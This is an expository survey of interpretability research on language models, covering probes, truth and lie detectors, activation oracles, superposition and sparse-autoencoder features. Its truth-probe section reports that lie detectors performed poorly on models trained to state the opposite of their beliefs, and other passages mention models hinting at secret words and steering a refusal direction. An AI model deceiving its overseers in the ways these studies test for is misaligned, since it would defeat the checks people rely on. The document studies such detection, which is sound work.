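It is harder to make an edit that changes nothing else. For example, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". It may use both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence, which makes "man" the subject. The same vector can carry both kinds of information, so an edit that removes information about number may also damage information about structure. If BERT then makes a mistake, a researcher could wrongly attribute it to the loss of number.

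This requirement counts against iterative null space projection, a common way to erase a property. A researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction it found from every activation vector, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe beats chance. By then the vectors may have lost many directions, any of which could also have carried other information. For instance, if the subject of a sentence tends to match the other nouns in grammatical number, erasing the subject's number also erases much of the information about theirs. A drop in performance after so much removal is weak evidence that the model used the property.

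Harding includes misrepresentation as a criterion because representations should help explain failures, such as the one with "waltzes", as well as successes. Yetman omits this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task, since the same activations could then represent number in one task and not in another. Tying representation to a task makes it harder to say what a model represents in general, but it gives experimenters something definite to test.

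### The dispute over truth probes

A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true might work as a lie detector. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six subjects, such as animals and cities, and the probes did well on subjects left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got accuracies between 69 and 97 per cent. They then tested the probes on statements negated with "not".

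Probes trained on ordinary statements classified negated scientific facts correctly only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent. Whatever the probes detected correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements, x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both near one half. For each pair, it minimises

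(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

A probe that tracks truth would satisfy this, but so would one that outputs 1 for every sentence without a "not" and 0 for every sentence with one, because both terms of the loss are then zero. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but the adjustment didn't work in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55 per cent.

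Better data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that applies even to a probe with perfect scores. To train and test a probe, we need statements whose truth we are sure of, and most of those are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would do just as well on them. It would also pass the test of adding up to 1, because every statement either has that property or lacks it. An accurate probe also doesn't have to reflect the model's own view. If my uncle is always wrong about the stock market, I can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but my forecasts aren't his beliefs. He doesn't act on them, so they fail Harding's use criterion.

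Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to this kind of criticism in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They assembled sets of simple, unambiguous statements, including negated ones, and checked whether probes trained on one set worked on others. They also found that shifting activations along a truth direction could make a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model uses the information as well as containing it. The result is less helpful for distinguishing truth from common belief, since a direction for "commonly believed" could have much the same effect on simple facts.

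Later work has raised the standard. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and use as criteria for counting a state as a belief. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) replace true-or-false probes with one that has more than two possible answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Detectors that had worked on models prompted to lie, including both activation probes, were much less accurate on these models. The exception was a judge that read the models' written reasoning, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

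### Describing activations in words

A probe answers one question, and it needs new training for the next. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. The user writes a question with a placeholder token for each activation vector v. Just after the oracle's second layer, the method adds v to the oracle's own state h at that token:

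h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added vector is always as long as h. The training data consisted of about a million examples, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations.

One test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

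It is often unclear where such answers come from. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods of the same type on questions such as which currency a country uses, and compared them with a model that saw only the original text and the question. With Llama, the better method and the text-only model both averaged 64 per cent. With Ministral, the text-only model scored higher, at 68 per cent against 61. The researchers also reconstructed the text from the activations and could answer many of the questions from the reconstruction. The model describing the activations might therefore recover the input and then rely on its own knowledge, which would tell us little about the model under study. When it knew facts that the model under study didn't, it tended to make up answers from what it knew.

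The secret-word test is less open to this objection, because the word wasn't in the text and the oracle had never learned it. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of their free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives its describer no text to recover, only the direction of a sparse autoencoder's latent, which it must label without seeing any example passages.

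Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train descriptions without knowing the right answers. One copy of a model turns an activation vector h into a short English text, and another turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The score compares their error with that of always guessing the average vector h̄:

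1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require readable text, so they first trained the copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the describer for drifting from that style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can be good enough to reconstruct a vector without being a true description of it. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but gives little information about its plot. The descriptions do contain false statements. For a passage about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions, although the general theme is usually right.

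Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore back up their descriptions with other evidence. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet to complete, and the description of its internal state suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and steered the model along the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house", which is good evidence that the state affects the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept such causal links but doubt the psychological labels. For example, a state described as the model believing it is being tested might only register that the prompt looks artificial.

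### Units chosen in advance

Natural language autoencoders describe one whole activation vector from one layer. Even a good description can't show that the information was spread over several layers, or that a single direction would have been enough. Oikarinen and colleagues define a unit as any part that yields a single number for each input, which excludes attention heads. A linear probe for a binary property returns one direction even if the property occupies several. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different data may then find different directions, each capturing only part of the property's representation.

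Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task involved after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it, so a search for selective neurons would have missed that information. But larger units aren't always better. Bau and colleagues found single neurons in image models that had recognisable meanings, and manipulating them changed the output.

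Researchers should test neighbouring levels too. After finding a selective neuron, they can check whether the rest of the layer performs the same function without it. If they find a pattern across a whole layer, they can check whether a few neurons are enough. In the toy network, this means changing a₁ and a₂ separately before drawing conclusions about the direction (1, 1).

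## Features as directions in activation space

A neuron is the most convenient part of a network to interpret, because it already exists and gives one number per input. If every neuron stood for one thing, understanding a network would mostly mean labelling its neurons and following their connections. Early findings were encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that, around 2015, researchers who inspected language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that reliably detect curves.

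The architecture also gives a reason to look at neurons. In an MLP block, the activation function σ acts on each neuron's sum separately, which makes the neurons' directions different from all the others. Elhage and colleagues say that these directions form a privileged basis. The residual stream doesn't have one. We could multiply everything that enters the stream by an invertible matrix and have every later part of the model undo the multiplication. The model would behave as before, although the numbers in the stream's activation vector would change.

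Even in an MLP block, many neurons are polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing it affects the model's behaviour for both concepts, to rule out a cat neuron that sometimes misfires on cars.

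Neuroscientists have long had a similar dispute about brains. One side, associated with Horace Barlow, treats single cells as detectors for features of the world. The other, associated with Donald Hebb, treats groups of cells that are active together as the unit. In a population code, each cell has a tuning curve, which means it responds most to one value, such as one direction of movement, and less to neighbouring values. The exact direction can be determined only from the activity of the whole group.

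### The linear representation hypothesis

Most interpretability researchers have settled on a version of the group view, in which a feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this linear representation hypothesis as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ = Σ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

- x is the input, such as a piece of text.
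- f(x) is the activation vector at one layer, a list of d numbers for d neurons.
- m is the number of features.
- zᵢ(x) is a single number, the degree to which feature i is present in x. It depends on the text alone, so it would be the same for any model.
- aᵢ is the direction for feature i, also a list of d numbers. It stays the same for all inputs.

Only the last step, the sum, is linear. Working out that a text is about cats may take many layers of non-linear computation.

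Suppose a layer has two neurons, with a direction (1, 0) for cats and a direction (0.6, 0.8) for happiness. A text with 2 units of cat and 1 of happiness gives the vector (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of this vector with the cat direction is 2.6, which is too high because the two directions aren't perpendicular. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly 2. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation is the claim that the layer's vector f(x) for an input x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the amount zᵢ(x) of that feature. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with f(x) is within a small error of zᵢ(x). "The cat direction" could mean either (1, 0), which adds cats to the vector, or (1, −0.75), which measures them.

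Much of the early evidence that features are directions came from word vectors. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to the vector for "queen". How often this kind of arithmetic works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of the analogies in an early test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

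A linear probe's accuracy also depends on which property it is trained to detect. Linear probes trained on Othello-GPT were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when telling black pieces from white ones, but 99 per cent of the time when telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Someone who had tried only the first pair of labels would have concluded that the model doesn't represent the board linearly.

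Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. One clear counterexample would refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute, and they doubt it deserves to be called a hypothesis. They want each claim to name the model, layer, feature and data, because results can depend on these. For example, one study they cite found linear representations for relations that are common in the training text, such as country and capital, but none for rare ones, such as company and chief executive.

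### Superposition

Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can store three features if the directions are allowed to overlap. Place three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- a₁ = (1, 0)
- a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The dot product of any two feature directions is −0.5. To read out a feature, we take the dot product of its direction with the activation vector and set any negative result to zero.

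| Features on | Read-outs | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the threshold removes all the interference, so the readout is exact. When two are on, each has a readout of 0.5. A neuron in the next layer that reads only the first direction therefore gets the same input whether feature 1 is fully on alongside feature 2 or half on by itself. When all three are on, the vectors cancel out, leaving the same activation as when no features are on.

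The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually off. If each of three features is independently on in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are on at once in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. That share rises to half if each feature is on half the time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually on, the network kept only the two most important and represented them at right angles. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

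Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves far more room for directions that are almost at right angles. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active at once, k² log m neurons are enough, up to a constant factor, to store m features and read each out linearly. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The number that can be active together grows much more slowly, since doubling k requires roughly four times as many neurons. A non-linear decoder would need only about twice as many.

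Superposition would explain why neurons are polysemantic. In the triangle, the first neuron's value depends on all three features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the feature directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. With directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), for example, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this case from overlapping directions.

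Interference can be useful when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so when "December" was present, the read-out for "Christmas" rose, and "Christmas" was probably in the passage too. This happened mostly when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. It suggests that the directions in a real model needn't be as far apart as possible, as they are in the triangle.

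### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features in superposition, someone has to find their directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from activation vectors alone. It takes an activation vector h, multiplies it by a matrix E and sets negative results to zero, which gives one activity s for each latent. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions:

ĥ = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

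Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the standard training objective, which apart from a constant factor is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few latents. Every direction dⱼ must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could make the penalty negligible by using tiny activities and very long directions. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active latents.

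In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The autoencoders had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, with sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256.

The equation for ĥ has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with dⱼ in place of aᵢ and sⱼ in place of zᵢ(x). If the hypothesis is true and training goes well, each latent should match one feature, and many researchers call the latents features. Some latents do appear to match features, such as one in the small model Pythia-70M that responds to words beginning with "w". But the objective rewards only good reconstruction from few latents, regardless of which directions the model uses. Joshi and colleagues stress that it also doesn't guarantee that the dictionary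 is unique or that its entries can't be split further.

### What counts as a feature

Whether a latent is a feature depends partly on the definition, and researchers use at least three.

One definition of a feature is a property of the input that people can understand, such as containing a dog. Elhage and colleagues find this too narrow. If AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on a chemical structure that chemists haven't yet recognised, that structure should count as a feature. But counting every function of the input would be too broad, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". They tentatively define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to test without building the larger network.

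Joshi and colleagues define a feature in purely geometric terms, as any subspace of the activation space, whether a line, a plane or something larger. Whether a feature means anything is a separate, empirical question. This definition is clear, but it makes the linear representation hypothesis trivial, because features are linear by definition.

Others define a feature by its role in the network. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity both predict a concept and affect how the model expresses it. Bereska and Gavves look for units that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not people can understand them.

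The direction discussed earlier was active on "primary" but made the model write "school". It represents the word "primary" if we judge it by the inputs that activate it, but looks more like preparation for the next word if we judge it by its role. Under the geometric definition, it is a feature whatever it does. The role-based definition best fits the search for a unit of meaning because it rules out directions that only correlate with something. It also leaves open whether the things a network computes with are single directions.

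### Days of the week on a circle

The days of the week form a cycle, which doesn't fit on a line. If Monday is day 0, we can place day α on a circle at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 on the first coordinate, so it can't distinguish them. Projecting the days onto a tilted line can separate all seven, but no line keeps every day next to both of its neighbours.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping latents that point in similar directions. They also proposed a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is made of two simpler ones. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as separate dog breeds might be. A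 circle cannot be split in either way, because the two coordinates of a point constrain each other. The groups for days, months and years were among the 30 most irreducible of 1,000 in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few other groups they could interpret.

Researchers tested whether language models use the circles on which they represent days of the week. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?", moved the point for Monday to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one from a question about the other day, so the circle's two dimensions carried nearly all the information about the starting day that the models used.

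Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't do the calculation on that circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers took the part of the activation vector that carries the sum in the prompt "6 + 8 =" and copied it into a question about months, and the model answered "February". When they copied in the other direction, the model answered an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never with a month.

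The model represents the sum on separate circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Multidimensional features therefore do take part in the computation, but the model doesn't add using the obvious circle of twelve months, so finding that shape in the activations was a poor guide to the algorithm.

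Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether the shape matters. They fitted a curve through Llama's average activation vectors for the seven days of the week, then moved the model's activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the line. Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day. The outputs strayed further from the model's normal ones along the line (0.93 on the paper's measure) than along the curve (0.34). Months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages gave similar results, with outputs straying 2.8 times as far along the line on average.

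Do these findings refute the linear representation hypothesis? They count against the version in which every feature has one direction. But a circle lies in a flat plane, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that linear needn't mean one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree, and replace each direction aᵢ with a matrix Vᵢ whose columns span as many dimensions as the feature needs:

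f(x) = Σ Vᵢ zᵢ(x)

Here zᵢ(x) is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day.

Prieto and colleagues show that a circle can arise from one-dimensional features. They built a network with one direction for each month. Because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, training arranged the twelve directions in a ring. A circle in a plot could therefore come from one two-dimensional feature or twelve overlapping one-dimensional ones. Only interventions like Wurgaft and colleagues' can show whether position along the curve affects the model's behaviour.

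Small recurrent networks are a harder case for the hypothesis that features are directions. In a study that Lee and colleagues cite, these networks encoded a token's position in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction, which produced concentric layers. This encoding is not linear in any plane. There is less evidence of such cases in large language models.

Curved features are a problem for sparse autoencoders because each latent has only one direction. To represent a point halfway between two axes on a circle of radius 1, two latents along the axes need activities of 0.71 each, for a total penalty of 1.41, while a new latent aimed straight at the point needs only 1. Training therefore favours extra latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents representing calendar years behaved like brain cells with tuning curves, some active for particular decades and others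 for one year in every ten. They conclude that the unit of interpretation should be the whole curve or surface. Dalili and Mahdavi built an autoencoder whose entries are subspaces rather than single directions. One entry represented all 12 months in calendar order, while a standard autoencoder relied mainly on 12 separate latents. However, the new design reconstructed activations less accurately on GPT-2.

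### The case for features as the unit

The theoretical argument for features starts from the sum that a neuron in the next layer computes with its weights w. If the activation vector f(x) is a sum of features, then

w · f(x) = Σ zᵢ(x)(w · aᵢ)

A neuron can detect cats in one step if its weights align with the direction that represents "cat" and are nearly perpendicular to the other active directions. It can combine "cat" and "asleep" just as easily. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear features are therefore the natural format for a network to compute with, since extracting a feature stored non-linearly would generally take more than one step.

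Steering provides causal evidence. Researchers at Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activity made the model's answers shift towards the bridge. Unlike the "primary" latent, its effect matches the inputs that activate it. Changing a model's activations along a single direction can also make it more or less likely to refuse requests, though Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

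Critics of features can point out that steering often makes a model's text less fluent or has unwanted side effects. Bhalla and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the wrong choice of unit. If a feature is curved, pushing along one direction moves the activations to values they don't normally take. The experiments with weekdays support this explanation, but a direction could also steer badly because the model never uses it.

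An intervention is most convincing when it works on a task that wasn't used to find the direction. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition problems to find the circles that represent the sum, then used those probes to edit activations on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and answers to all three kinds of question shifted as predicted. The researchers had to magnify the change tenfold, so other parts of the activation vector probably represent the sum too.

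They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that layer's MLP block. Each is active for many different sums, so it would be hard to label from examples alone, but its activity makes sense once we know which feature it contributes to. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. A neuron in the group for period 10, for example, is active for sums with particular last digits and writes to the circle for last digits.

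## Atomicity: whether features are the smallest meaningful parts

If features are the units of a network's representations, there should be a definite list of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that researchers could go through such a list for a whole model and check, for instance, that it will never lie. For that to work, the list would have to be the right one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is

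- unique, so that there are no rival versions of it,
- complete, so that it leaves nothing out, and
- atomic, so that no unit divides into smaller ones.

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are the obvious candidates for the smallest meaningful parts, but researchers choose how many to train, and the same activations can give a dictionary of 1,000 latents or 100,000. If latents were canonical units, a larger dictionary would keep every latent from a smaller one and add any that were missing. In practice, it often replaces some of the smaller dictionary's latents as well.

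### Splitting and absorption

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of feature splitting. A small dictionary has one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger dictionary has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. The general punctuation direction is still there in a sense, because each of the new latents includes some of it, but no latent in the larger dictionary is active for all punctuation.

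Sometimes a larger dictionary still has the general latent, but that latent is no longer active for some of the cases it used to cover. This is called feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active for female words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active for "Lily", because another latent represented that name.

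The autoencoder's training objective favours a punctuation latent that stays off for commas, even if the network itself uses one direction for every punctuation mark. Let p be that direction and c a perpendicular direction for whatever is special about commas, both of length 1, so that a comma gives the vector p + c. Two separate latents need an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along p + c gives exactly the same vector with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

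In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

They then found a latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The model could still identify "short" as beginning with S. When they ablated latents one at a time, ablating a latent for the word "short" affected this answer most. That latent pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction but was about five times as active as the general latent would normally be. After they removed that component, ablating the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the spelling. So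 the model seems to use one "starts with S" direction for spelling, which the dictionary splits among several latents.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by others. They are less worried about splitting, since separate latents for capital and small L are easy to find and may even be convenient. Absorption is harder to notice because the top examples for the S latent all fit its label and give no reason to check whether the latent fires on "short".

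Bussmann and colleagues changed how the autoencoder is trained to reduce absorption. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, as must a larger group that contains them, and so on. The early latents therefore can't rely on later ones to represent what they miss. The reconstructions were slightly worse, but much of the absorption went away, so at least that much of it came from the autoencoder and not from the language model.

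### Stitching, and the parts of Einstein

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call SAE stitching. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it novel. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. They could then swap the latent, along with any similar ones, for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

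A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the larger dictionary's increase. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues doubled the dictionary size four times, up to 12,288 latents, and found novel latents each time, so the smaller dictionaries were clearly incomplete.

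Other latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents from the smaller ones, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents.

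*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether latents from a real model are combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

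That is good evidence that the parts mean something, but weaker evidence that the latents aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may well contain something specific to Einstein. A direction can also overlap with others without being made of them. A meta-SAE might well have found "December" inside "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' network, although the two were separate features by construction. *MetaSAEs*, a 2026 follow-up, adds a training penalty that discourages latents a small second dictionary could rebuild. This might give more atomic directions, but it doesn't show whether the network represents Einstein as one thing.

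Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that canonical units exist. They studied two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they advise picking whichever dictionary size suits the task.

### The same data with different seeds

Uniqueness is easier to test. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They paired the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and between the two decoder directions. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B,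 30 per cent of latents were shared.

Many of the unshared latents have poor labels, but not all are junk. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The nearest latent in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, so anyone who had trained only that autoencoder would have missed the first latent.

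Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of latents appeared in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words and other surface details.

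The unstable latents didn't reappear individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they tended to occupy the same region across runs.

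They also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of the latents were stable, even though automated labels could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something about the trained network that a high label score may not.

### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who earlier worked out how many features a layer can store, argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that atomic features may exist after all. They start from the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K out of M feature directions, and that the features can be recovered from the vector. They also assume that the data are rich, which roughly means that every combination of K features occurs in many different proportions.

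Their uniqueness theorem shows that any other dictionary that reproduces all the vectors exactly must use at least K active entries for some input. If it has fewer than M entries, it must use at least 2K for some input. For example, if there are 1,000 atoms and no input needs more than 10, a dictionary of 999 entries will need at least 20 for some input. The theorem also shows that no different dictionary has the same M and K.

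Peng and colleagues explain the idea with a person whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. The person could save effort every morning by describing the view with one word, "sidewalktree". But a tree standing alone would then be a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words instead of one. If trees and sidewalks also occur apart, separate words are more efficient.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, and for them there is a second result, the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A dictionary of size m, trained to near its lowest possible error with the right sparsity, approximately recovers every atom for which

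pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant. Common atoms come first. A larger dictionary keeps them and adds rarer ones. The guarantee is modest, though: if the shares fall off as 1/i², the guaranteed number of atoms grows only with the square root of m. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered many more.

This gives a different account of splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has one latent for them, the best choice is a blend that is active for all pets. If it has two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general latent disappears. With three, it can represent each atom separately, so "pet" returns. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules.

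### Dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents

They tested this on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, mainly so that software can compare texts. For each model they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072.

In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, again at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Matching latents by when they were active gave somewhat lower figures, 60 and 66 per cent. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15 per cent and usually about 1 per cent.

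General features did sometimes disappear and return. The table shows, for each two-letter beginning, the percentage of inputs that activated the Gemini latent for inputs beginning with "a".

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 98 |

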